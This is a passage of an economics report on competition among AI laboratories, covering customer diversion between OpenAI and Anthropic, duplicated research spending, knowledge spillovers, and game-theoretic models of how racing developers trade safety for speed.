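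### Customers who pay two laboratories

Diversion is harder to see when a business adds a second laboratory without leaving the first. Suppose a company that pays OpenAI $1,000 a month starts spending $600 on Claude and reduces its OpenAI bill to $700. In a count of customers, Anthropic gains one and OpenAI loses none, but half of the $600 is money the company used to spend with OpenAI.

Fradkin found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign of experimentation. But these firms were mostly choosing among OpenAI's own models, so the Azure figures are weak evidence about rivalry between laboratories.

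More direct evidence comes from Ramp, an American company that sells corporate cards and expense software. Ramp (2026) uses the card payments and invoices of more than 85,000 firms, and counts a firm as a laboratory's customer if it paid that laboratory anything during the month. Ramp also sells a product for managing AI spending, and its customers are not a random sample of American businesses.

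| Month in 2026 | Paid for any AI | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 46.8% | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| March | 50.4% | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 50.6% | 34.4% | 32.3% |

In January, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded in *Anthropic's breakout month* that businesses were adding Anthropic rather than leaving OpenAI for it. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and both laboratories lost about 4% of their customers each month. The similar loss rates are weaker evidence than he suggests. OpenAI had about twice as many customers, so its losses came to about 1.5% of all the businesses on Ramp. If all of those customers had moved to Anthropic, they would have made up about two-fifths of its new customers that month. The overlap is more convincing, because a business that had switched would not still be paying both.

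Between January and March, Anthropic gained 11.1 points and OpenAI lost only 0.7, which fits Kharazian's conclusion. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that in April, by contrast, Anthropic gained 3.8 points, OpenAI lost 2.9, and the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only 0.2. Some of the businesses that left OpenAI may already have been paying both, so these figures are not a count of direct switches. Still, OpenAI's loss was about three-quarters the size of Anthropic's gain, and almost none of that gain can have come from more businesses buying AI.

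A single month's figures could mislead, and OpenAI did not keep shrinking. In September, 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Ramp had revised its method by then, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. Only 55.9% of businesses paid for any AI that month, so at least 28.5% paid both laboratories, which is at least 65% of Anthropic's customers.

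Users of cheap models also tend to keep paying the leaders. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 5.8% of businesses that bought AI in June used platforms offering open and Chinese models, and 96.4% of those also paid OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Their median spending on AI was $248 per employee that month, about 23 times the median for all AI buyers. Ramp infers that these firms are doing more with AI rather than replacing the leaders. But these figures would not show whether a firm that still pays OpenAI is sending it less work.

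In February, Anthropic won about 70% of first-time buyers in direct contests with OpenAI, according to Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*. A count of buyers treats these businesses as market expansion. But many would probably have bought from OpenAI if Anthropic had not existed, in which case their purchases were business stealing even though no customer switched.

Estimates of Google's share vary widely by source. Google had 1.9% of token spending on Ramp in October 2026, but it includes Gemini with its Workspace office software at no extra charge, so Ramp's payment records can miss much of Gemini's use. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) puts Google's share of large companies' spending on language models at 21% in 2025.

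### What growth hides

The same article shows how a laboratory can lose share without losing revenue. OpenAI's share of this spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. These figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues cite another Menlo estimate, that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. OpenAI needed the market to grow only 1.85-fold in two years to offset its lost share, so its revenue from these customers almost certainly rose.

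*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* also reports that only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a company they already used. It concludes that businesses rarely replace one laboratory with another. This conclusion applies to existing contracts. Most of Anthropic's gain must have come from new spending, and the figures do not show who would otherwise have received that money.

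Company accounts show the same growth. OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, and Anthropic's reached about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that close to 53% of people were using generative AI within three years of it reaching the mass market.

Growth weakens the case that entry is excessive because it reduces the waste from a surplus firm relative to what buyers gain. This effect is smaller when research budgets also grow, as those of the two leading laboratories have.

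The other effect comes from shortages. Kharazian wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic was turning away revenue because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. If a rival takes a customer from a laboratory with a queue, the laboratory serves the next customer in the queue and loses nothing. A newcomer's sales are then effectively all new to the market. But if chips are scarce for everyone, the newcomer may get its chips by outbidding an existing laboratory, which then has to serve fewer customers.

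Even without shortages, a laboratory's growth does not show that it lost no business to a rival. Suppose existing laboratories sell 100 units. A newcomer enters and later sells 60, while the older laboratories grow to 240. If they would have grown to 290 without the newcomer, 50 of its 60 units are stolen business, even though the older laboratories' sales more than doubled.

Total gains can also overstate the value of an additional laboratory. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. Most of that value would remain without any one laboratory if its users could move to a similar product. Only the part that would disappear is a reason to have the additional firm.

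### Falling prices and the cost of research

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. In a 2026 successor article, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report a similar fall in what they call the price of intelligence. In a 2026 preprint, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du estimates that token prices fell 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and attributes the decline mainly to technology until May 2024 and to competition after that. Du's concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five.

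These price falls are for a given level of ability. Customers kept moving to better models, so the average price they paid hardly changed in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. The laboratories rarely cut the price of a proprietary model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, as Anthropic did with Claude 4 Sonnet. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed in February, so a laboratory may have only months to recover what it spent on each model.

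Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that businesses paid an average of $0.68 per million tokens in September 2026, 41% less than in March, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced price cuts. Part of the fall reflects a shift towards cheaper models.

*Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, notes that price should approach marginal cost in a competitive market. Open models come closest to this, because any company with enough chips can download one and sell access to it. Open models cost 87% less than closed ones that score equally well on tests, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Customers evidently pay a large premium for something the tests do not measure, perhaps reliability, privacy or a trusted name.

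If that premium disappeared, business stealing would do society very little harm, but no laboratory could pay for research out of its sales. Suppose a laboratory that keeps 85 cents of each dollar cuts its prices by 41% while its serving cost stays the same. It then keeps 44 cents on what it used to sell for a dollar, and must sell almost twice as much to pay for the same research. If the price falls to 20 cents, it keeps 5 cents and must sell 17 times as much. Laboratories without a rich parent company or patient investors would leave the market. As in the price war described earlier, the market could end up with fewer firms than would be best.

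A general price cut may bring in too little new use to keep total spending from falling, at least at first. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell the same open model and found that a 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more use. That figure includes customers who switched sellers, so use across the whole market must respond less. The estimate covers day-to-day changes, and businesses may take much longer to find new uses for cheaper models.

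Ramp's figures for autumn 2026 show how easily a price cut can look like business stealing. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October, total token use rose 37.1% and OpenAI's share of it fell from 40.2% to 37.2%, so OpenAI's customers used about 27% more tokens. OpenAI still took in about 14% less money because its tokens became cheaper, and most of that loss was a saving for its customers. Total spending rose 8.9%, while OpenAI's share of it fell from 44.2% to 35.1% and Anthropic's rose from 51.3% to 60.5%. OpenAI's lost revenue equalled about two-fifths of Anthropic's gain, so the spending figures alone might seem to indicate a diversion ratio of 40%. Ramp warns that this sample, which covers only firms using its token-management product, is not representative.

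### Expansion or a contest for shares

On one reading of the evidence, the laboratories have mostly enlarged the market. New models on OpenRouter seldom visibly reduced the use of other companies' models, most of Anthropic's business customers kept paying OpenAI, and revenue grew quickly at both. If this reading is right, another laboratory would do little harm to its rivals, and even a modest benefit to its customers could justify its fixed cost.

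On the other reading, growth has hidden how much the two laboratories compete for new customers. Both would have grown anyway as models improved and prices fell, and each new customer who chose one was lost to the other. In Ramp's data, Anthropic's adoption quadrupled in the year to April 2026, while OpenAI kept most of its existing customers but barely grew despite rising demand. If many of Anthropic's new customers would otherwise have chosen OpenAI, the diversion ratio was high even in the months when hardly anyone switched.

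Cheap, fast models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash seem more likely to have expanded the market than to have taken customers from rivals, because their users often had no earlier model to abandon. The most capable models sold to businesses, especially for programming, seem to compete more for existing customers, because the leading products are similar and the buyers already use AI. As fewer businesses remain that have never bought AI, market growth will hide less of the business that laboratories take from one another. By September 2026, at least half of the American businesses on Ramp that paid for AI were already paying both OpenAI and Anthropic. A new laboratory would need to persuade these businesses to pay for a third service or give up one of the two they had.

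## How much research and training is duplicated

Businesses that already pay two laboratories may gain little from a third model. The third laboratory's research could still justify its cost if it leads to a discovery the other two would have missed or made much later. If it only repeats their work, society pays for the same discovery three times.

### A race for one prize

Suppose a discovery is worth $16 billion and whoever makes it first collects the full amount. An attempt costs $1.5 billion and has a 50% chance of success. If several firms succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

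When the attempts are independent, like separate coin tosses, the first one adds $8 billion of expected value. The second matters only if the first fails, so it adds $4 billion. The third adds $2 billion. The fourth adds only $1 billion, less than it costs, so a planner would stop at three.

A firm deciding whether to enter looks at its average chance of winning. With ten firms in the race, somebody almost certainly succeeds, and each firm expects a tenth of the prize, about $1.60 billion, which covers the cost of an attempt. An eleventh firm would expect $1.45 billion, which does not cover the cost, so it stays out. The tenth firm adds only about $16 million to the expected value of the race. The rest of its $1.60 billion is business stealing, because it comes from lowering the other nine firms' chances of winning, before any firm has a product to sell.

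If all the attempts rely on the same untested idea, they succeed or fail together, so a second attempt adds nothing and the planner wants fewer of them. But five firms still enter, each expecting a fifth of $8 billion. In the middle row of the table, a common obstacle decides all the attempts together half the time, and they are independent otherwise.

| How attempts are related | Best number | Value after costs | Number under free entry | Value after costs |
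|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | $9.5 billion | 10 | $1.0 billion |
| Half the time, all succeed or fail together | 2 | $7.0 billion | 7 | $1.4 billion |
| Always succeed or fail together | 1 | $6.5 billion | 5 | $0.5 billion |

Real research also takes time. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm chooses an investment x at the start, which buys a chance h(x) of making the discovery in any given year. If V is the value of the prize on the day of winning, a is the combined yearly chance of all rivals and r is the yearly discount rate, the firm's expected profit is

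V·h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x

When a firm invests more, it becomes more likely to make the discovery first, which lowers its rivals' expected prizes. Firms ignore this effect on one another, so for any given number of firms, each invests more than is best for society. If research has economies of scale at first, too many firms also enter, and each stays too small to use those economies fully. Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows, although the discovery still arrives sooner.

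Lee and Wilde (1980), in another *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed how firms pay. Each firm pays a fixed cost F to enter and then spends x a year until somebody wins, which gives an expected profit of

(V·h(x) − x)/(a + h(x) + r) − F

In Lee and Wilde's model, where firms pay for research yearly, each firm spends more as the number of rivals grows. More rivals shorten the race, which reduces both the firm's expected research bill and its expected prize, so speeding up becomes more attractive. Loury's findings that firms overinvest and that too many enter still hold. AI laboratories make both up-front and yearly commitments. Anthropic's binding contract with Amazon resembles Loury's up-front investment, while its cancellable contract with SpaceXAI is closer to Lee and Wilde's yearly spending.

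Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation past the best level for society, but that competition in selling existing products reduces innovation compared with monopoly. AI laboratories compete in both, so this theory alone cannot show whether they do too much research.

### When the race produces too little research

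In the example so far, the winner collects everything the discovery is worth. If the discovery is worth $64 billion to society but the winner can collect only $16 billion, the planner wants five attempts. Ten firms still enter, which is still too many.

If each attempt instead has only a 10% chance of success, free entry brings in two firms, because a third would expect to take in just $1.45 billion, less than its costs. The planner would want fourteen, since a discovery is worth $64 billion to society. Free entry can therefore put too many firms on the projects most likely to work and too few on the difficult ones. Training a larger version of a proven model is probably closer to the 50% case, and looking for a replacement for today's designs is probably closer to the 10% case.

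The example also assumes that two successful firms together earn as much as one would alone. If they instead undercut each other until neither earns anything, as in the price war described earlier, an attempt pays only if it succeeds and every other attempt fails. With the original example's one-in-two chance of success, each attempt is worth $2 billion when there are three and $1 billion when there are four. The market stops at three, the number the planner would choose when the prize equals the discovery's full value.

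It also stops at three if one firm makes all the attempts, because an additional attempt helps that firm only when its others fail. Sah and Stiglitz reached a similar result in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*. In their model, the number of projects and the effort spent on each did not depend on the number of firms, and the market did less research than would be best for society. The number of laboratories is therefore a poor measure of how many attempts are under way, since one laboratory can pursue several approaches. Anthropic's 85% gross margin suggests that successful AI companies have not yet competed their profits away, so AI at present seems closer to the case in which they share the prize.

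### Why rivals choose similar methods

Competing firms also tend to choose methods that are too similar. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) fixes the number of firms at two to study which projects they choose. Society benefits only from the better result, while the firm that achieves it takes the whole reward. Similar methods tend to succeed or fail together, and in the model a firm must spend more to move away from the common approach.

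In the coin-toss example, two firms using the same method have a 50% chance that at least one succeeds, and each expects to earn $4 billion before costs. If one of them switches to an independent method, the chance rises to 75%. Society gains $4 billion, but the firm that switched gains only $2 billion. The other $2 billion goes to its rival, which now wins alone more often. If switching costs $3 billion, society would benefit but the firm would lose money, so both firms keep the same method. Dasgupta and Maskin also found that competition encourages research that is too fast and too risky.

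*The road not taken* analyses how many approaches firms try and how often they duplicate one another. In general the market may try too many approaches or too few, but it always tries too few in a large class of models where firms sell identical products and search for cheaper ways to make them. The article therefore recommends subsidies for projects with high development costs and high potential payoffs. Its main results assume identical firms with unlimited budgets, which few AI start-ups have.

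The problem of similar methods seems relevant to AI. Most leading language models are variations on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj say in *Old Moats for New Models* that its early success strengthens the claim that it is a "dominant design", which an industry adopts and then improves in small steps. They mention alternatives such as liquid neural networks, which may need less computing and be easier to interpret, but are unsure whether these will catch on. The laboratories have also moved towards training their transformer models in virtual environments.

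A shared design doesn't prove that laboratories run the same experiments, since they could be using transformers for different purposes or improving different parts of them. Similar test scores are weak evidence too, because models trained on the same public text and for the same tests may score alike even if their developers worked differently. Customers also pay more for closed models than for open ones, which suggests that the models differ in ways the tests don't measure. Measuring the duplication directly would require comparing the laboratories' experiment records, which they keep secret.

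### Research that helps rivals

A firm's research can also save its rivals work. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen distinguished this effect from business stealing by using two measures of how close American firms are, one based on the technologies they work on and the other on the products they sell. A maker of phones and a maker of medical scanners might both develop image sensors without sharing customers, so one firm's discoveries can help the other without taking any of its sales. An analyst can estimate each effect separately if firms do better when others with similar technologies spend more on research and worse when others with similar products do.

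Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, found that spillovers are much larger than business stealing. They estimated that the gross return to society from research is at least twice the return to the firm that pays for it. Suppose a firm spends $100 more on research and earns $20 more a year. If $5 of that is taken from rivals and other firms gain $25 from its discoveries, society gains $40, twice the firm's own return. To show that research caused the gains, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons unrelated to a particular firm's prospects.

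The gap between the social and private returns to R&D does not seem to have shrunk. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) estimated that the return to society was about four times the private return and found that spillovers were as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s. In the working paper for that study, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, they used data up to 2015 and found that the ratio had risen from three to four.

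These estimates come from firms in many industries and concern how much each firm spends on research. They suggest that society would gain if the average firm spent more, but they don't show that it would gain from another firm. A second laboratory has to learn much of what the first already knows before it can add anything. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research benefits society less because it is more often in technological niches. AI laboratories, however, work on methods that many other companies use, so their spillovers may be larger than average.

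### How quickly rivals catch up

The time a rival takes to match a new capability suggests whether it copied the work or was already doing it. A laboratory needs months to design and train a model, so a rival that responds within a week must have had its own version almost ready, as OpenAI presumably did when it responded to Google in August 2024. If so, both companies paid for similar improvements at the same time.

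The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "multiples" for discoveries that several teams make independently. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that multiples understate how much research is repeated, because historians seldom record the teams that tried and failed. Knowing that something is possible also helps others repeat it. Historians of the transistor estimated that by the end of 1947 about twenty-five organisations could have made one if they had simply known that it was possible. When an AI developer releases a better model, every rival learns that such a model is possible, even if the developer keeps the method secret.

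Fourteen companies had surpassed the original GPT-4 within about a year and a half of its release. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the best open models of 2026 were about six months behind the frontier. The two lags are not directly comparable, because the first is measured against a single model and the second against a frontier that keeps advancing.

If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, as the estimates cited earlier suggest, a follower's final training run costs about 40% less after a six-month delay and about 65% less after a year. The follower can also skip experiments whose results have become public. A laboratory that copies after a year repeats much less spending than one that secretly pursued the same idea from the start. When a rival that already has a large research budget catches up quickly, this suggests costly duplication, while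 slow, cheap catch-up suggests a useful spread of knowledge.

When laboratories search independently, total spending is much higher if they can't copy each other's discoveries. Suppose each of four laboratories spends $2 billion a year and has an independent 10% chance each year of making a discovery. The first success comes after two and a half years on average, at a total cost of $20 billion. If the others can then copy it almost for free, they stop searching. If they have to find it themselves, each laboratory spends $20 billion on average, and the total is $80 billion.

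### How knowledge leaks

Laboratories have few legal means of keeping their discoveries to themselves. Azoulay and colleagues (2024) considered patents a weak defence for AI models because much of the underlying research may count as an abstract idea, which American patent law does not protect, and because the field moves faster than the patent office. The transformer, for example, spread widely because rivals read about it in a paper that anyone could download.

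But scientific papers leave out much of what a laboratory needs. Azoulay and colleagues compare training a model to a craft. Experienced researchers develop an intuition for which designs and settings will work, and they use trial and error to solve problems that textbooks do not cover. A newcomer without such researchers has to repeat the trials. In the early years of genetic engineering, the basic science was public, but the techniques spread slowly because newcomers had to learn them by working alongside the pioneers.

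People carry this knowledge with them when they change jobs, as the former OpenAI leaders behind Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab did. A new company that hires experienced researchers can avoid many failed experiments. But the researchers' former employers lose their labor, so some of the saving is a transfer from one laboratory to another.

Laboratories can also release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its answers. A follower can then skip its first training run, but it cannot tell from the weights which experiments failed or how the developer prepared its data.

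Through distillation, a developer can learn from a stronger model even if its weights are secret. The developer sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $8,000 at $4 per million tokens. Even at ten times that price, the cost is trivial beside a laboratory's research budget. The leading laboratories generally forbid this, but it can be hard to distinguish a rival's questions from ordinary use. Distillation gives a follower many of the results of the stronger model's training, but not the ability to find the next improvement.

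Letting rivals copy a discovery cheaply avoids duplicated research, but it can also remove the reason to do the research. In the coin-toss example, a lone laboratory expects to earn $8 billion from an attempt that costs $1.5 billion. If four rivals can copy its discovery for nothing and share the prize equally, it still expects $1.6 billion. With five such rivals, it expects only $1.33 billion, which is less than the attempt costs, so nobody makes the attempt and society loses an expected net gain of $6.5 billion.

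Azoulay and colleagues expected AI developers to protect their gains mainly through secrecy and know-how in the short run. They doubted that either would keep capable newcomers out for long, especially once skilled staff became less scarce and moved more freely. They still expected a few large companies to dominate, because developers also need computing facilities, the ability to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, ways of measuring performance, private data and the information that users generate. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, at a retail cost of about $10 billion.

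Azoulay and colleagues' prediction has been partly right. Few companies are at the leading edge, but two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, began as new companies that rented computing from the giants. They built their own models, whereas Azoulay and colleagues expected newcomers to build applications on someone else's. Computing is still a much greater obstacle for newcomers than ideas, so a new laboratory can start with knowledge that others paid for and still have to spend billions to use it.

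If AI laboratories published all their capability findings immediately, none would need to rediscover a rival's result. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers this ideal form of open source in a model that treats the laboratories as competitors in a patent race. No laboratory can then get ahead, so the contest for leadership disappears. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use the findings too. The companies in the model still share a commercial prize, but a real laboratory that published everything might have trouble raising money for its next experiment.

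### An estimate for 2026

Company accounts give the size of research budgets but not how much of the work repeats a rival's. The following estimate therefore combines known spending with guesses about the overlap. It covers only the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use for research and training, and it depends on these assumptions:

- **OpenAI's budget.** OpenAI spends the $50 billion on computing that Epoch AI expects in 2026, and 62% of it goes to research. That is the share of its 2025 payments to Microsoft that it recorded as research and development. This gives about $31 billion.
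- **Anthropic's budget.** Anthropic spends as much on computing in the fourth quarter as it did in the third, which would bring the year to about $28.7 billion. Research takes 66%, as it did in the first half of the year, which gives about $19 billion. This figure includes the company's own use of Claude.
- **Final training runs.** They take a tenth of research computing at both companies, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024.
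- **What counts as repeated.** Work counts if the other laboratory had already done it or was doing it at the same time, so that one of them could have avoided the cost by sharing. The total cannot exceed the smaller budget, which is Anthropic's.
- **How much is repeated.** The percentages in the first two rows of the table are guesses. The low case treats every released model as a different product and most experiments as original. The high case treats all final runs and most experiments as copies.

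| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs that repeat a rival's | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Other research computing that repeats a rival's | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Anthropic's research computing that repeats OpenAI's | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| Repeated spending at the two companies | $3.4 billion | $9.5 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Share of their combined $50 billion | 7% | 19% | 31% |
| Repeated spending with a third laboratory of Anthropic's size | $6.8 billion | $19.0 billion | $31.2 billion |

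The last row assumes that the third laboratory repeats the same proportion of its work. Google DeepMind could be that laboratory, though Google does not publish a comparable budget for it. The repeated share of all three budgets would be 10% in the low case and 45% in the high case.

These figures leave out researchers' pay and the spending of xAI, Meta and the Chinese laboratories, which makes them too low. In the other direction, they are inflated by the premium that Anthropic paid for chips at short notice, which is a transfer, and by its staff's use of Claude for ordinary office work, which is not research.

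Sharing might not save all of this money either, because companies could spend the savings on moving faster. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. On that assumption, three equal laboratories that had been doing identical work could pool their computing and either progress about 73% faster or keep the old pace with a third of the computing. They would save the full amount only if they kept the old pace.

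The fixed cost of entry already includes this repeated spending. The amount of repetition matters for judging entry mainly because it shows how much of a laboratory's budget produces new knowledge. Suppose a laboratory just earns back what it spends, repeated research is worth nothing, and each dollar of new research is worth two dollars to society, in line with the lower ratio from Bloom and colleagues. The laboratory is then worth its cost to society as long as no more than half of its research spending repeats others' work. If the ratio is four, as Lucking and colleagues estimate, the limit rises to three-quarters.

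The low case is well within both limits, the middle case is exactly at the stricter one, and the high case exceeds both. The test is rough because the average firm in the American data also duplicates some research, so the ratios may already reflect part of that waste. The test also leaves out the fact that a laboratory can bring down prices for customers by repeating a rival's work.

### What parallel attempts are good for

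Even if half of a laboratory's research repeats a rival's, that research may still have been worth doing, because nobody knew beforehand which attempts would succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that society should usually pay for several projects on any important problem and accept that some will make the same discovery. The exception is research whose economies of scale outweigh the benefit of trying different approaches.

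Parallel research can be cheap, as in the earlier example of a race between four laboratories. One laboratory working alone would take ten years and spend $20 billion on average. Four would take two and a half years on average and spend the same total, provided they all stop once one succeeds. Society would get the discovery seven and a half years sooner, and the only extra expense would be the set-up costs of the other three laboratories.

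That result depends on attempts being independent and on each year of work having the same chance of success, but AI research often builds on earlier steps. If every laboratory has to complete the same ten experiments before it can try something new, four laboratories run forty experiments, and the thirty repeats don't bring the discovery any sooner. Some repetition is still useful as a check, since a result found in only one laboratory might be a mistake. But companies that keep their results secret can't use each other's work as confirmation.

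A better argument for additional laboratories is that they may try different ideas. Within one company, the same managers decide which ideas get scarce chips, and they may be wrong. Google's researchers published the transformer, but OpenAI was first to turn it into a product that millions of people used, ChatGPT, in 2022. If Google had been the only laboratory, the technology would probably have reached the public later. Dasgupta and Maskin add that sometimes only one approach to a problem is right, and nobody knows in advance which. Variety is then especially valuable, because one laboratory's failure makes success more likely for those that chose differently.

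This favours a newcomer whose researchers disagree with the existing laboratories about what will work. A sixth laboratory that hires from the other five and distils their models would be cheaper to start, but less likely to try approaches the others had rejected.

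## Whether more laboratories mean more danger in economic models

A laboratory that tries an approach its rivals rejected may discover something they missed, but it may also fail in a way they would not. The welfare figures for the seven-firm market do not include any damage a failure would do to people outside the market. Counting that damage lowers the best number of firms.

### Harm in the seven-firm market

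Suppose that each firm also does expected harm of h million dollars to outsiders. A firm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1.4 billion of damage, for example, has an h of 1.4, which is 1.4 times its set-up cost. If the firms do not have to pay for this harm, their profits stay the same and seven still enter. The best number of firms now satisfies

(N_opt + 1)³ = 64/(1 + h)

If N can be a fraction, the best number of firms falls from three to two as h rises to about 1.4, and to one when h reaches 7. If N must be a whole number, it falls sooner. The third firm adds $0.56 million to welfare before harm, so welfare is higher without it once h exceeds 0.56. The second firm adds $3.44 million, so the same is true of it once h exceeds 3.44.

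| Harm per firm ($ millions) | Best number of firms | Welfare with the best number ($ millions) | Welfare with seven firms ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 27.0 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 25.5 | 21.0 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 23.6 | 14.7 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 1 | 16.0 | −24.5 |

Once h passes 3.5, the seven firms together do more harm than good, although a single firm would be worth having until h reached 23.

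In the example, each firm does the same harm however many rivals it has. If a newcomer also makes the existing firms less careful, its entry adds more than its own harm. Suppose each firm's harm, in millions of dollars, is 0.2 times the number of firms in the market. The seventh firm then does $1.4 million of harm itself, and its arrival raises the other six firms' combined harm by $1.2 million. If competition instead made firms more careful, a newcomer could reduce total harm.

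Several economists have modelled how competition affects the care that AI developers take. Most fix the number of developers in advance, so their models show how an additional developer would change the danger but not whether one would choose to enter.

### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

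Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e on average, so the team gains ε·s·e/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = µ/(e·n)

If that number is above 1, teams take complete precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as more teams join, because a team with a lower chance of winning has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous.

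Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e set to 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

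When µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in ability, and five teams are more dangerous than two whatever the teams know about capabilities. When µ is 5, ability matters much more than risk-taking. If each team then knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team rarely wins a race of five. At this level of enmity, µ must be above about 3.8 for five teams to be safer than two.

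When teams' capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind. With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer. This case probably fits frontier laboratories best because they publish test scores and release their models, although each keeps its newest work private for a time.

Suppose the model allows free entry, e and µ are both 1, a working AI is worth $100 billion to its builder, competing costs $4 billion, and nobody knows anyone's capability. With n teams, each wins with probability 1/n, and the winner's AI works with probability 1/n, so each team expects 100/n² billion dollars before costs. Five teams enter and break even. The chance of disaster is 80%, and the five teams together are worth nothing after costs, even before counting any harm to outsiders. A lone team, with no rival to beat, would have taken complete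 precautions and been worth $96 billion. Each newcomer therefore reduces its rivals' chances of winning and makes the winner's AI less likely to work.

### Dividing the same resources among more firms

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model differ in ability but do not compete for staff or chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Each firm wants to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety reduces the risk of "doom" but delays the arrival of AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry devotes more of the pool to speed and less to safety.

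A much simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 researchers are split equally among N firms, and each firm divides its researchers between speed and safety. A firm's chance of finishing first is its share of all the work on speed, and the chance that its system is safe is the share of its own researchers who work on safety. The firm earns nothing unless it finishes first with a safe system. Each firm then assigns (N − 1)/(2N − 1) of its researchers to speed, which is 33% for two firms, 40% for three and 44% for five. These percentages are also the chance that the winner's system is unsafe. The total number of researchers never changes, but a firm with more rivals can take more of their chance of winning by moving people to speed.

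Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that once the market exceeds a critical size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

Suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of bringing the winner $10 billion and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion. Even the winner expects to lose $12 billion, so all firms would prefer that nobody built it. If three rivals will race to build it anyway, a fourth firm expects to lose $20 billion by staying out. Joining gives it a one-in-four chance of winning and reduces its expected loss to $18 billion. It would stay out only if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe by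 about two percentage points or more.

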